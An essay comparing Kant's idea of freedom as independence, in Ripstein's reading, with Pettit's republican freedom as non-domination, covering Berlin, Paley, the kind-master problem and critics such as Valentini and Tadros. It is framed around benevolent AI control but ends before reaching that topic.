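# Kantian independence and republican non-domination: two accounts of freedom from another's power, and what each says about benevolent AI control

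## Why a kind master is a problem for theories of freedom

Kantian independence and republican non-domination are two accounts of political freedom, which depends on how other people and the state stand towards a person. The first comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and its best-known recent defender is the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. The second comes from a tradition of writers from ancient Rome to the English and American revolutions, which the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived towards the end of the twentieth century. Defenders of both accounts hold that a person under another's power is unfree even when the other is kind. They therefore reject the more familiar view of freedom as non-interference, on which people are free so long as nobody actually obstructs their choices. This disagreement also bears on a newer possibility,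 an AI that can direct or override people's choices and does so for their good.

The usual test case is a slave with a good-natured master. The law allows the master to make the slave do any work, sell the slave or have the slave beaten, but the master does none of these things. The slave chooses their own trade, keeps the earnings and marries whom they like. It makes no difference to the case whether the master is fond of the slave or merely lazy, as long as the master never gives an order.

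### Non-interference and the master who does nothing

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic modern statement of freedom as non-interference in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969). He defined negative liberty as the area within which people can act without obstruction by others. Someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree for that reason, because no person is obstructing them. Someone too poor to buy bread is unfree only on the further theory that other people's arrangements keep them poor. By this definition, a slave whose master never interferes is free, and may be freer than a hired labourer with a strict employer, because the slave may be able to do more without obstruction.

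Berlin accepted the political version of this result. He allowed that a "liberal-minded despot" might leave subjects a large measure of personal freedom, because negative liberty concerns the extent of control and has no logical connection with its source. He therefore distinguished the question "Who governs me?" from "How far does government interfere with me?" Berlin thought self-government might on the whole protect civil liberties better than other regimes do, but that this would be a fact of experience rather than part of the meaning of liberty.

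A kind master may give orders only for the slave's good, or may hold power over the slave without using it. The first master still interferes, since Berlin argued that closing every door to a person but one is coercion, however noble the prospect behind it, and that people coerced for their own good lose liberty even if the coercion is justified. Only the second master is a problem for the view that freedom is non-interference, because he commits no act of obstruction.

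A defender of non-interference can accept that a well-treated slave is free and still hold that slavery is unjust and degrading, and that the slave's good fortune may end at any moment. Berlin insisted on keeping such values apart: liberty is one thing, and equality, justice and happiness are others. The reply is consistent, but it implies that some slaves are entirely free. As Kleingeld observes in setting out the republican view in *Me, My Will, and I*, slavery is the paradigm of unfreedom, the case that gives talk of liberation and emancipation its meaning. A definition of freedom should fit that case. Kleingeld also doubts the phrase "benevolent master", because a really benevolent person would not own slaves. That is a fair objection to the label, but the problem remains for an heir who inherits slaves where the law forbids freeing them, and who never gives an order.

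### Paley's despot

William Paley, an English clergyman and utilitarian (someone who judges laws and actions by the happiness they produce), was early and unusually frank in accepting that people could be free under a kind ruler. Cambridge University made his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) part of its curriculum, so the book shaped the political thinking of the English elite well into the next century, according to *Paley's Moral Philosophy* (Le Mahieu 2002). Paley wrote that if a despotic prince's edicts were likely to serve the people's welfare as carefully as the resolutions of a popular assembly, absolute government would be "no less free than the purest democracy".

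The sentence is conditional, and in context Paley is a more interesting opponent than it suggests alone. He offers two ideas of civil liberty. On the first, which he thinks is more accurate, civil liberty is the absence of any legal restraint that does not do more good than harm to the public. A traveller from the Levant locked up in quarantine, with a guard ready to shoot, has therefore lost no civil liberty. (Berlin would say that the traveller has lost some liberty for a good reason, so the two men are not defending quite the same view.) The second idea, closer to ordinary speech, is that liberty is security against useless and harmful laws in the future. Paley's examples of this idea could have come from a republican. People say the Swedes lost their liberty when their king took power from the diet, although the laws stayed the same or became milder. Parliament surrendered the nation's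 liberty when it gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of law, and would have done so even if the king had issued only wise proclamations or none.

Paley and the republicans agree that an unused power can take away freedom, but they disagree about why. Paley thinks people lose freedom when they have more reason to expect oppression, as the Swedes did without the diet. If that expectation is removed, they have lost nothing, so the despot can be compatible with liberty. He therefore complains that writers who define liberty by consent to the laws, or by the separation of powers, describe the safeguards of liberty rather than liberty itself. On his view, a slave is unfree to the extent that his master might turn cruel, so a slave whose master is certain to stay kind has lost nothing. A republican has to show that this slave is unfree too.

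Richard Price, a dissenting minister who supported the American colonists, distinguished in *Additional Observations* between a free government and a government under which people enjoy freedom. Even the most despotic government may happen to leave its subjects at liberty. For Price, a state is free when its own will governs it, through the votes of all its members or through representatives they all help to appoint. A kind master's slave is in the same position as the despot's subjects. The slave may live just as a free person does, but only because the master allows it.

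### Being one's own master

The idea that freedom depends on the terms on which one lives is much older than Price. Roman jurists classified persons by whose power they were in. A person under nobody's power was *sui iuris*, "of one's own right", or one's own master; anyone else was *alieni iuris*, under the right of another. Slaves were in the power of their masters, and children, even grown ones, were in the power of their fathers. A slave whose master beat them every day had the same status as one whose master never raised a hand. Both modern accounts inherit this indifference to treatment, but they do not inherit the Roman scheme unchanged. In Roman law, an adult son under his father's power was a free citizen but not his own master. Later political writers tended to merge being free with being one's own master.

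Republican thinkers applied the contrast between free person and slave to whole peoples. *Free From What?*, Moyn's (2025) review of Skinner's work, traces the ideal from Roman jurists and admirers of the lost republic to John Locke, the eighteenth-century Whigs and the American revolutionaries. On Skinner's reading of Locke, a people with no say over who rules them live in a kind of servitude, even if the ruler is benevolent. The same reasoning applies to colonies, whose standing is the same whether the imperial power treats them well or badly.

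Kant himself used the phrase *sui iuris* in the theory of law and politics he published in 1797. In Ripstein's reading, according to a review of *Force and Freedom* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, being *sui iuris* is basic to Kant's concept of freedom, and its opposite is the condition of a slave or serf subordinated to another's will. Kant had made a related point decades earlier, in notes in his own copy of a book he published in 1764. He wrote that human beings depend on many things outside them, but that subjection to another person's will is harder than this "yoke of necessity". Weather and hunger, for example, limit what people can do without subjecting them to anyone's will. Rousseau, whom Kant was reading closely in those years, wrote in a line Berlin quotes that the nature of things does not madden us and only ill will does. Rousseau's remark, as it stands, does not apply to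 a kind master, who bears no ill will. Kant's note does, because it concerns subjection to another person's will, whether that will is good or ill.

Modern defenders of both accounts claim for everyone a status that some men once enjoyed by denying it to others. Moyn points out that the ancient republican ideal suited proud masters, who were free from others' power partly because they held power over women and slaves. Kleingeld records that Kant reserved full citizenship for economically independent men and denied women the chance to earn it.

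### External freedom, free will and self-mastery

Berlin also used the phrase "being one's own master" to introduce his second concept, positive liberty, and the shared phrase has caused much confusion. Positive liberty begins from a person's wish that their life should depend on their own decisions. Berlin then described how the idea had gone wrong. A person who is no one's slave may still be a slave to their passions. If so, they must have a higher, rational self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Someone else may know better what the higher self wants, and when they force the person to do it, they can claim that the person has really chosen it and is freer for being forced. This argument removes the problem of the kind master, but only by accepting that a wise enough master could make slaves free by commanding them.

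Neither account examined here equates freedom with self-control, because both concern external freedom, which depends on how people stand to one another, while self-control lies within one person. A castaway alone on an island can have no master, even if he can't control his drinking. A slave may have perfect self-control, like the Stoic sages Berlin described as retreating into an "inner citadel" where no tyrant could reach them, and still be as much a slave as before.

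The distinction needs particular care with Kant, because he also wrote at length about freedom of the will, the question whether reason can determine what a person wills independently of desire. In one of his examples, a man's will is free even while another person coerces him. A ruler threatens to hang the man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. According to Kant, the man becomes aware of his freedom because he recognises that he could refuse. Kleingeld argues that Kant nevertheless gave political freedom and freedom of the will the same structure. Political freedom is independence from compulsion by another's choice, and freedom of the will is independence from compulsion by one's own sensible impulses. If she is right, Kant's moral psychology borrowed its vocabulary from politics, and the likeness gives no reason to read his politics as a theory of self-control.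 When Berlin placed Kant among those who find freedom in mastery over desire, he was describing Kant's ethics. Ripstein begins from Kant's separation of ethics from right, the part of morality that others may enforce. According to the legal review site Jotwell's summary of his book, the basis of right is the ability to decide for yourself what your purposes will be.

Skinner made a similar point for the republican side in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, a lecture in Berlin's honour. He disputed the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's proposal that every claim about freedom has the same form: an agent is free from some constraint to do or become something. Skinner argued that being one's own master does not by itself distinguish Berlin's positive concept, since it can mean only that no one else is master. In MacCallum's terms, the disagreement over the slave is about what counts as a constraint.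 Berlin counted acts of obstruction, while Skinner also counts living at another's mercy, and a person can be in that condition without having a divided self.

### The revival of both accounts

Skinner and Pettit revived the republican idea in political philosophy in the 1980s and 1990s, Skinner mainly as its historian and Pettit as its theorist, above all in *Republicanism* (1997). In *Liberty as Independence*, Skinner (2025) traced the idea from antiquity to the age of revolutions. According to Queen Mary University of London's summary, *What does it mean to be free?*, it was the dominant ideal until opponents of radical democratic movements overturned it in the eighteenth century. Moyn's review dates the change more narrowly, from the late 1770s to the 1790s, a period that includes Paley's book. Skinner argues that elites wanted to keep the people from ruling while assuring them that their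 persons and property were safe, and that a kind of liberty that did not require self-government suited this aim. Even if this history is right, it cannot settle the philosophical dispute, because a correct definition can serve a bad cause. Moyn complains that Skinner discusses what people should be free from but says hardly anything about what freedom is for.

The Kantian revival has a different source, Ripstein's *Force and freedom* (2009), which set out Kant's legal and political philosophy as a system independent of his ethics and built on each person's claim to be their own master. The two revivals share so much vocabulary that they are easy to confuse. Skinner uses "independence" for the republican idea. His test of liberty, as quoted in the Irish Times review of *Liberty as Independence* (2025), is whether someone is "subject to the arbitrary power of any other person or institution".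 Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it at will, unchecked by those under it, even if it does only good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains republican liberty as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power". Kleingeld goes further and places Kant himself squarely in the republican tradition.

Both accounts hold that a kind master's slave is unfree, but they explain why in different terms. On Kant's account of freedom as independence, the slave is unfree because the master decides which purposes the slave's body and belongings may serve, even when the master's decision is to let the slave choose. On Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, the slave is unfree because the master can interfere in the slave's choices at will and the slave has no control over that power. These could be two descriptions of one idea, or two ideas that happen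 to agree about slaves.

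## Kant's account of freedom as independence

Kant stated his account of political freedom in one sentence of the *Doctrine of Right*, his 1797 theory of law and politics (cited as 6:237, the volume and page in the standard edition). The book covers almost every directly political topic he treated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. In paraphrase, every human being has exactly one right just by being human, the right to freedom, which means independence from another person's choice so far as it can coexist with everyone else's independence under a universal law. Kant called this the innate right, and he used most of the terms in the sentence in technical senses.

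### The innate right

A right is innate if a person has it without doing anything to get it. Acquired rights begin with an act, such as buying a horse or signing a contract. Kant attached the innate right to "humanity", by which he meant the capacity to set purposes and pursue them, as Love (2025) explains in *The Right to Freedom*. People therefore have it regardless of rank, merit or character.

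Kant defined freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice". "Choice" translates *Willkür*, the capacity to set a purpose and take up means to it. People can wish for things they can't bring about, but they can choose only what they think is within their power. In Ripstein's example, a person can wish to walk on the moon and be home in time for dinner but can't choose to. This distinction limits what the right to freedom protects. If someone longs for a neighbour's friendship and the neighbour ignores them, the neighbour has disappointed their wish but hasn't constrained their choice.

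The constraint must also come from a person, so a thing cannot take away anyone's independence. In the older translation, *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant defined a person as a subject to whom others can impute actions, and a thing as anything to which they cannot.

On Love's reading, everyone can have full independence at once, because a right to direct one's own will never included a right to direct anyone else's. The clause about coexistence therefore doesn't require anyone to give up some independence so that others may have some. A "universal law" holds for everyone alike, so it can't let one person command another but not the reverse. Kant also thought it inconceivable that two duties could conflict. Two grounds of obligation may conflict, but at most one of them is a duty. So when two people seem to have incompatible rights, at least one of them is mistaken about what their right is.

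Kant thought the innate right already contained several things, including innate equality, which means that others cannot bind a person to more than that person can bind them to in return. This does not require equal wealth or talent. A lender can bind a borrower to repay without violating this equality, because the borrower could bind anyone they lent money to in the same way. Slavery violates it because the master binds the slave to obey, while the slave cannot bind the master to anything. Kant inferred from this equality that every human being is their own master, so the Roman status of *sui iuris* belongs to everyone from birth.

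People are also "beyond reproach" until they do something that affects another's rights, so nobody begins life owing obedience for some earlier fault. Finally, they may do anything to others that does not in itself diminish what is theirs. Kant's example was speech, even insincere speech, since listeners decide for themselves whether to believe it. Love notes that this permission does not extend to perjury or threats of violence. On this view, freedom of expression is the innate right applied to speech, and a law against threats does not reduce it.

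The kind master violates innate equality before he does anything, because he can bind the slave at any time without being bound in return.

### Purposes and means

Kant did not say exactly when one person's choice wrongfully constrains another, as Wright (2022) notes in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”*. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* supplies a definition, starting from the idea that persons set purposes and need means to pursue them. Their means are their own powers of body and mind and whatever else they have a right to use, such as their property. People remain independent, in Ripstein's words, if "nobody gets to tell you what purposes to pursue with your means" (quoted in Valentini, *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*). By this definition, a kind master's slave is not independent, because the master is entitled to give orders at any time, even if he never does.

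Ripstein thinks there are only two ways to violate someone's independence. One is to damage or restrain the person's means. Someone who handcuffs a pianist, or breaks the pianist's fingers, leaves the pianist unable to pursue any purpose that needs those fingers. The other is to use a person's means for a purpose they have not agreed to. Ripstein imagines a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoride. The patient's teeth may be better for it, but the dentist has decided what to do with them. Ripstein treats this kind of use as the more basic wrong. In his view, even an injury is wrong mainly because someone else has decided what the pianist's hands can do.

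Many actions upset other people's plans without doing either of these things. Someone buys the last quart of milk in the shop or stands where another person had hoped to stand. A worker declines to join a project. A landowner takes down their own fence, exposing a neighbour's crops to the wind. The people whose plans fail still have all the means they had before and the same authority over them. Only the circumstances in which they use those means have changed. Ripstein argues that nobody could be independent of all the effects of other people's choices unless the law restricted those people's freedom. A right to find milk in the shop, for example, would require other shoppers not to buy the last of it.

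Property fits the same pattern, since ownership is a kind of authority. An owner, as Ripstein puts it in *Property and Sovereignty*, gets to tell others what to do within the scope of what they own. Kant thought that rights over external things also need a public authority to settle and enforce them. Force can be rightful too, if it removes an obstacle to someone's freedom. Police who drag a kidnapper away from his victim touch him for a purpose he has not agreed to, but they do so to restore the victim's freedom, which he had no right to take.

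Ripstein often describes the wrong of using people as "choosing for" them, and Wright argues that threats do not fit this description. Suppose a gunman orders a man to dance. The man dances to avoid being shot, so he acts on his own purpose, and a prouder man might refuse. Kant held that others can force a person to perform actions that serve their ends but can never force him to have an end. Wright concludes that the threat is wrong because it restricts the man's options. Ripstein cannot easily accept that, because he says merely narrowing someone's options does not wrong them.

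We can avoid part of the difficulty by saying that the gunman makes the man's legs serve the gunman's amusement without the man's consent, whatever the man's own purpose in moving them. But employers who offer wages also get other people's legs to serve their purposes. The difference is that the gunman threatens something that already belongs to his victim, while employers only hold back their own money. So even the simplest case of coercion depends on knowing what belongs to whom, and Ripstein's critics have concentrated on that point.

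### Form, relation and interests

Independence in this sense is formal, relational and indifferent to interests. The three terms are easy to run together, but each excludes something different.

Independence is formal because it concerns only whether people's choices can coexist under a common rule, whatever those people are trying to achieve. Kant illustrated this with a sale. When a merchant buys goods to resell, the question of right is whether both sides freely agreed. It does not matter whether the merchant will make a profit, or whether he wants the profit to fund a hospital or pay a gambling debt.

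Kantian independence is relational because it describes how persons stand to one another. A hiker trapped by a rockfall and a hiker trapped behind a door that someone has bolted may have the same space to move in and the same chance of getting out, but only the second has lost independence, because only the second is subject to another person's choice. Love therefore separates the Kantian right to independence from any right to well-being, or to resources considered simply as things a person has or lacks. Poverty can still be relevant to right. Many Kantians, including Love, argue that a society violates people's freedom when it chooses to deny them what they need for agency or equal citizenship.

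Finally, independence does not depend on people's interests, because one person can wrong another whether the other ends up better or worse off. The fluoridated patient benefits but is still wronged. This claim is stronger than the claim that independence is relational, since a theory could hold that wrongs exist only between persons and still define a wrong as making another person worse off. It also differs from the claim that independence is formal, since a theory could ignore people's aims and still count the resulting benefits and losses.

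### A nap and a shop

Ripstein's best-known example of a wrong without harm comes from *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), which argues against the view, associated with John Stuart Mill, that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is out, without damaging the lock, and naps in the owner's bed. He brings his own clean sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves everything as he found it. The owner never finds out, and is no poorer or less comfortable than before. The stranger has still wronged the owner, because he used the owner's bed for his own purpose without permission.

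The owner's distress at learning of the nap cannot be what makes it wrong. In this version the owner never learns of it, and even if they did, they would be upset because they thought someone had wronged them. A better reply is to change the harm principle. As Edwards observes in *Harm Principles*, philosophers defend many different principles under that name, and many objections succeed against only some of them. One version would allow the state to prohibit a harmless act if permitting acts of that type would lead to harm. If people could enter houses freely, some would steal, and residents would sleep badly. This version can justify a trespass law that covers the nap, but it does less well at explaining why the owner in particular has a complaint against this careful sleeper, which is what Ripstein's account is meant to explain. He calls his alternative the sovereignty principle, after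 Mill's own remark that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds.

Ripstein also gives an example of the opposite case, a harm without a wrong, which Valentini retells with names added. Sam opens a shop next to John's, sells similar goods more cheaply and leaves John much worse off. Sam has probably harmed John more than repeated naps would, yet on Ripstein's account he has not wronged him, because he has neither used John's premises, stock or labour for his own ends nor damaged them. John has lost his customers, but they were never among his means. If Sam had blocked John's door or spoiled his stock, he would have wronged him even if the loss had been far smaller.

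Mill would have agreed about Sam. He accepted that people who succeed in a competitive trade profit from others' losses, and he thought society should generally allow this because competition serves the general interest. He therefore had to show that the benefits outweighed John's loss. Ripstein does not need to weigh them, because John could be entitled to keep his customers only if he could bind them to go on buying from him, and innate equality gives him no such power.

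### Why independence is not a quantity

Love reports that many scholars still read Kant's account in terms of non-interference. On that reading, the innate right entitles each person to the most non-interference compatible with an equal amount for everyone else. Paul Guyer, for example, describes freedom on Kant's view as something to be "maximally but equally preserved".

Love tests the translation on a law against assault. If freedom is non-interference, the law takes some freedom from the would-be attacker and gives some to the victim. That trade may be an excellent one, but something besides freedom has to explain why the victim's freedom matters more, since stopping an assault and committing one are both interference. On the Kantian view, the attacker loses nothing that his right to freedom gave him, because it was a right to direct his own will, not the victim's body. The law therefore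 secures the victim's freedom without diminishing the attacker's.

This answers the objection that Ripstein took as his starting point, that liberty cannot set its own limits. He traces the objection to Samuel Taylor Coleridge, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated it. On this view, one person's liberty to drive fast conflicts with another's liberty to cross the road, so a theory of justice must bring in some other value to decide between them. The objection is serious if liberty means being able to do what one likes, but Ripstein replies that people's freedoms do not conflict if freedom is independence.

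Counting options also gives odd results in single cases. Love points out that a patient who accepts the only promising treatment for a disease makes an important free choice, despite having almost no options. On the Kantian view, releasing two people from a master also cannot justify subjecting another person to one. That trade makes sense only if independence is a quantity to be increased, and Love holds that subordination which violates the right to freedom is categorically impermissible.

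The same reasoning removes any presumption in favour of a small state. That presumption rests on the idea that all interference reduces freedom, so every law needs a justification that outweighs the loss. On Love's view, the right amount of government is whatever it takes to secure everyone's freedom, and a government can make people unfree by doing too little as easily as by doing too much. Officials still have to make trade-offs, such as weighing safety against light pollution when they place street lamps. But they are weighing interests, and people's rights follow from the decision.

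A person may still be more or less independent, even if independence is not something to maximise. The napping stranger decides how one bed is used for an hour, while a slave's master can decide about everything the slave does. Both violate independence, but an adequate account should explain why slavery is incomparably worse. A Kantian can explain the difference by how much of a person's life is subject to another's choice. This measures the scope of the wrong without equating freedom with the number of things a person can do, and it does not permit anyone to trade one person's subjection against another's.

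### The charge of circularity

Ripstein avoids conflicts between people's freedoms by building "one's own means" into the definition of freedom. Valentini argues that this makes the theory circular. In outline, her argument is:

1. The right to freedom is the ground of all other rights.
2. The right to freedom is each person's right to be independent of the will of others.
3. To be independent is to be able to use one's own means for one's own purposes, robustly unhindered by others. ("Robustly" means that the others would not hinder one even if they or the circumstances changed in various ways.)
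4. One's own means and purposes are those one has a right to.
5. So the right to freedom is the right to use the means, and pursue the purposes, that one already has a right to.

If the conclusion is true, we can't work out people's rights from what freedom requires, because we would have to know their rights before we could tell who was free. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Valentini defends with the case of a thief. If a person's "own" means were whatever they happened to be holding, police who stopped a thief would violate his freedom, and Ripstein plainly doesn't think they would. Valentini makes the same point about Sam and John. Sam does John no wrong only if fair dealing in a market entitles people to whatever they gain by it, but John Rawls, for one, held that the state must correct market outcomes when they become too unequal.

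Valentini adds that defining freedom in terms of rights has the strange result that people who pay a just tax or are justly imprisoned lose no freedom. She also finds Ripstein using a second, more ordinary sense of freedom when he calls force against the kidnapper coercion, since the kidnapper has no right to the purposes that the police frustrate. That ordinary sense could not support a theory of justice either, because it would protect whatever people happen to possess, and people's purposes conflict.

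Wright presses the objection against Ripstein's simplest example, in which a customer buys a shop's last quart of milk before another shopper can. Until then, the shopper, who has enough money, can choose to buy milk there that evening. Afterwards, the shopper can only wish for it. The purchase therefore seems to affect the shopper's capacity to choose and not just the success of a plan. It looks innocent because everyone assumes that the shopper had no right to the milk. They might be slower to assume this if the shop were the only source of fresh food for miles.

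In the abstract of *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012), Ripstein answers that the theory looks circular only to someone who misconstrues the Kantian idea of a right. Love develops a similar answer. A theory of freedom is "moralised", in the objectionable sense, if it starts with non-interference and then borrows a separate list of rights to decide which interferences count. The Kantian theory starts instead with each person's right to direct their own will, and being free in the relevant sense just is having others respect that right, so the theory needs no separate list. Love's account is also explicitly about one kind of freedom among several, so a Kantian can say that a justly convicted prisoner has lost some other kind.

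This is a good answer for a person's body. We don't need a prior theory of property to say that people's hands are their own, because a human being cannot pursue any purpose in the world without a body. Wright grants that bodily rights may partly limit the circle. The answer also covers more of the shop example than Valentini allows. Even without a theory of markets, we can conclude that John has no right to his customers' business, because they are persons and he could have that right only if he could bind them to trade with him.

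In the rest of the example, whether Sam may open a shop on that street, own those premises and keep all the profit depends on rules about land, trade and tax. People could be equally independent of one another under many such rules, so on these questions Valentini is right that the idea of independence cannot settle who owns what. She proposes defining freedom without mentioning rights, and then asking separately how much of it each person should have. She later developed such a conception with Christian List. List and Valentini (2016) also call it *Freedom as independence*, but it is deliberately free of moral content, and Love therefore rejects it as incompatible with the Kantian view.

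### The charge of emptiness

Andrea Sangiovanni, who reviewed *Force and Freedom* alongside Valentini, doubts that the innate right could yield a system of rights even if the circle were harmless. Ripstein describes both critics as objecting to the excessive formalism of the project, which they think leaves it unable to determine which restrictions and permissions are appropriate. The reasoning can take this form:

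1. The innate right requires only that each person's use of what is theirs be consistent with everyone else's under universal law.
2. Many different schemes of property, contract and taxation meet this requirement.
3. A principle that many schemes meet gives no reason to prefer one of them.
4. So the innate right alone cannot tell people which rights they have, and any theory that does must rely on other values.

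Wright makes the related point that if freedom consists in having whatever entitlements the institutions assign, then any complete and consistent set of entitlements would make people free, including clearly unjust ones.

Ripstein accepts much of this. He says that Kantian rights are partly indeterminate, but not in a way that causes problems for the account. Love's discussion shows how that could be so. The innate right gives a system of rights its form but leaves much of its content to public lawmaking. For example, it does not tell people which side of the road to drive on. It does require them to have a common rule, and it forbids any one person to impose a rule on the rest, because that person would then be their master. Once a legislature acting for everyone has chosen a side, each driver has a duty to keep to it and a right that others do the same.

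The reply refutes the claim that any consistent set of rules would do. A consistent code would still violate innate equality if it allowed slavery, or if one citizen wrote it for all the others. But which side of the road to drive on is an easy case, because almost nobody minds which side is chosen. People care a great deal about how much land one family may own, or what the owner of the only food shop owes to the hungry, and calling these matters indeterminate does not help a legislature decide them. If deriving all rights from freedom means deducing them from it, Sangiovanni's objection stands. Ripstein can defend the weaker claim that a right is legitimate only if it can belong to a system of equal independence, and that such a system needs some authority to complete it.

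### Rights and interests

Victor Tadros made a different objection in his review article *Independence without Interests?* (2011). He agreed that independence is an important source of rights. What he denied is that an adequate account of rights can leave people's interests out. Interests here are the things that make a life go better or worse for the person living it, such as health, privacy and freedom from pain. A version of the argument might go as follows:

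1. An account of rights should explain which rights people have and why some violations are much worse than others.
2. Independence explains only that one person has used or damaged another's means without permission.
3. Acts that fit this description equally well can differ enormously in gravity, and the difference lies in what they mean for the victim's life.
4. So an adequate account of rights must refer to interests as well as to independence.

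Suppose a passenger touches a sleeping stranger's hair, and a doctor performs an intimate examination on an unconscious patient without consent or a medical reason. Neither leaves any trace, and neither victim ever finds out. Both have used another person's body for their own purposes. The doctor's act is far worse, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning how much sexual and bodily privacy matters to people. A Kantian can rank injuries by how much they reduce a person's powers, so that a broken hand is worse than a bruised one, but neither victim here loses any powers.

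The nap shows that someone can violate a right on a particular occasion without setting back any of the owner's interests. This does not refute Tadros. People may still have exclusive rights over their bedrooms because they have a strong interest in a place that no one else may enter. A right that exists to protect an interest can apply even when that interest is in no danger, just as a speed limit applies on an empty road.

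In his 2012 reply, Ripstein answers four other critics but not Tadros, though his distinction between form and matter suggests how he could respond to Tadros. Interests belong to the matter of public lawmaking, so citizens may consider safety, comfort and privacy when they decide what the law of trespass should be, provided that the resulting law treats everyone as their own master. This is plausible for property and traffic, but less convincing for the right to one's own body, which Kantians say people have before any legislature acts. In that case, the difference between the passenger and the doctor remains unexplained.

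Ripstein cannot treat this as a minor amendment. Tadros argued that if rights rest partly on interests, the state matters less in making them enforceable than Ripstein believes.

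## Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination

Pettit defines freedom by who controls a person's choices. He begins with a single choice and brings in property and law later, whereas Ripstein has to know which means belong to a person before he can say whether anyone has violated their independence. Pettit has defended his account since the 1990s and reworded parts of it several times. The latest version is in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks people should object to being another person's inferior rather than to domination as such.

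### Choices, interference and power

For Pettit, a choice is a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. At election time, for example, a worker might speak for the government, speak against it or say nothing. Two ways of doing something count as different options only if the difference matters to the person choosing or matters by convention. Posting a letter to the newspaper and emailing it are therefore normally the same option.

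Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. A censor who seizes the letter removes an option. A fine replaces the option of speaking with that of speaking and paying. Someone who falsely tells the worker that the newspaper has closed misrepresents an option. According to Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, a reward that the worker can refuse is not interference, because it leaves the old options in place and adds another. A reward that the worker cannot refuse reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty, even if the worker welcomes it.

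Interference with any option counts against a person's freedom, even if the person would never have taken that option. Pettit takes this point from Berlin, who observed that if only obstacles to our actual wishes made us unfree, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Berlin compares options to doors, and says that freedom requires all of them to be open, not just the one a person happens to push. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at his own discretion, so that people can walk through the door they choose only because he lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and he thinks it makes a choice unfree just as active control does.

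In Pettit's 2026 example, an employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time, the employer lets the worker say what they like. The employer has not interfered, but could at any moment have replaced the option of speaking with that of speaking and losing the job. The worker therefore speaks by the employer's permission, and Pettit says that they enjoy latitude but not liberty.

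On Pettit's account, an agent dominates a person in a choice to the extent that it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. The agent may be a human being, a company or a state. Poverty and sexist customs are not agents, so they do not dominate anyone in this sense, but they can put some people at the mercy of agents who do.

Pettit also requires the dominating agent to know about the power. An employer who mistakenly believes that the law forbids political dismissals has the material resources to interfere but, strictly speaking, cannot use them. This condition helps Pettit answer critics who say that his definition makes everyone unfree all the time. They argue that any six of seven passengers on a train dominate the seventh, because the six could overpower the seventh if they joined forces. Pettit replies that the six are only a possible group, and a possible group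 has no power over anyone. In his contrasting example, a café full of hostile racists dominates a newcomer even before anyone speaks, because each racist knows that the others would support them if they taunted the newcomer or ordered the newcomer to leave.

If a legislature now forbids dismissal for political speech and enforces the ban, then on Pettit's view the worker is free in that choice as soon as the protection is in place, even if nothing visible changes at work. He compares such laws to antibodies in the blood, whose presence makes a person immune whether or not the person ever meets the disease.

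### How the meaning of "arbitrary" changed

Republicans traditionally called a power to interfere at will arbitrary, and Pettit used the word in *Republicanism* (1997). He defined interference as arbitrary if nothing forced the interferer to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. A kind master's interference is therefore arbitrary even if he tracks his slave's interests perfectly, because nothing forces him to. The relevant interests were those the people affected would state themselves, not those a wiser observer might ascribe to them. For government interference, *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains, they were the interests that citizens share according to their own judgements.

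In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so that interference counted as domination unless the people subject to it controlled it. He thought "arbitrary" misleading because it suggested that the interference was morally wrong or followed no rules, but a master who follows strict rules of his own making still dominates people.

The two wordings can give different results in a paternalist case. Suppose a man gambles away his wages every month, although he says sincerely that he wants to save for a flat. A court puts his sister in charge of his money. She must spend it according to his stated goals, and an auditor checks her accounts and will replace her if she doesn't. The man cannot instruct her, appeal against her decisions or end the arrangement. Under the 1997 wording, her power is not arbitrary, because the auditor forces her to track her brother's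 interests as he describes them. Under the 2012 wording, she dominates him, because the court and the auditor control her power and he does not. If he had given her his bank cards himself, on the understanding that he could have them back at a week's notice, she would not dominate him under either wording, even on days when she refused him money.

Someone might reply that the man also has an interest in running his own affairs, and would say so if asked. In that case the sister is not tracking all his interests, and she fails the 1997 test too. Pettit seems to have meant something like this well before 2012, so the later wording may only make it explicit. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, a reply to a critic, Pettit (2006) explained non-arbitrary interference as interference controlled by the person who undergoes it. His model was the crew who keep Ulysses tied to the mast because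 he ordered them to. Still, the 2012 wording excludes a reading that the 1997 wording allows. The 1997 wording does not say who must do the forcing, so a reader who cared mainly about good treatment could accept an outside supervisor.

By 2026, Pettit was using "arbitrary" again, with a footnote distinguishing an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The first is an unchecked power, however its holder uses it. The second would be a power to interfere unjustifiably, which nobody could identify without deciding which interferences are justified. An employer who may fire anyone at will holds an arbitrary power, even if the only people ever fired were thieves. A tax inspector may sometimes make an unreasonable demand, but the inspector's power is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense if any taxpayer can check it by appealing to an independent tribunal.

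Pettit says that writers who overlook this distinction wrongly conclude that his definition of freedom depends on values. His own phrasing had encouraged that conclusion. In a 2006 article he wrote that people are free to the extent that nobody "is able to interfere with them on an arbitrary basis", which applies the word "arbitrary" to the interference. But in the same article he insisted that whether interference is arbitrary is a question of fact.

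### Free persons and the eyeball test

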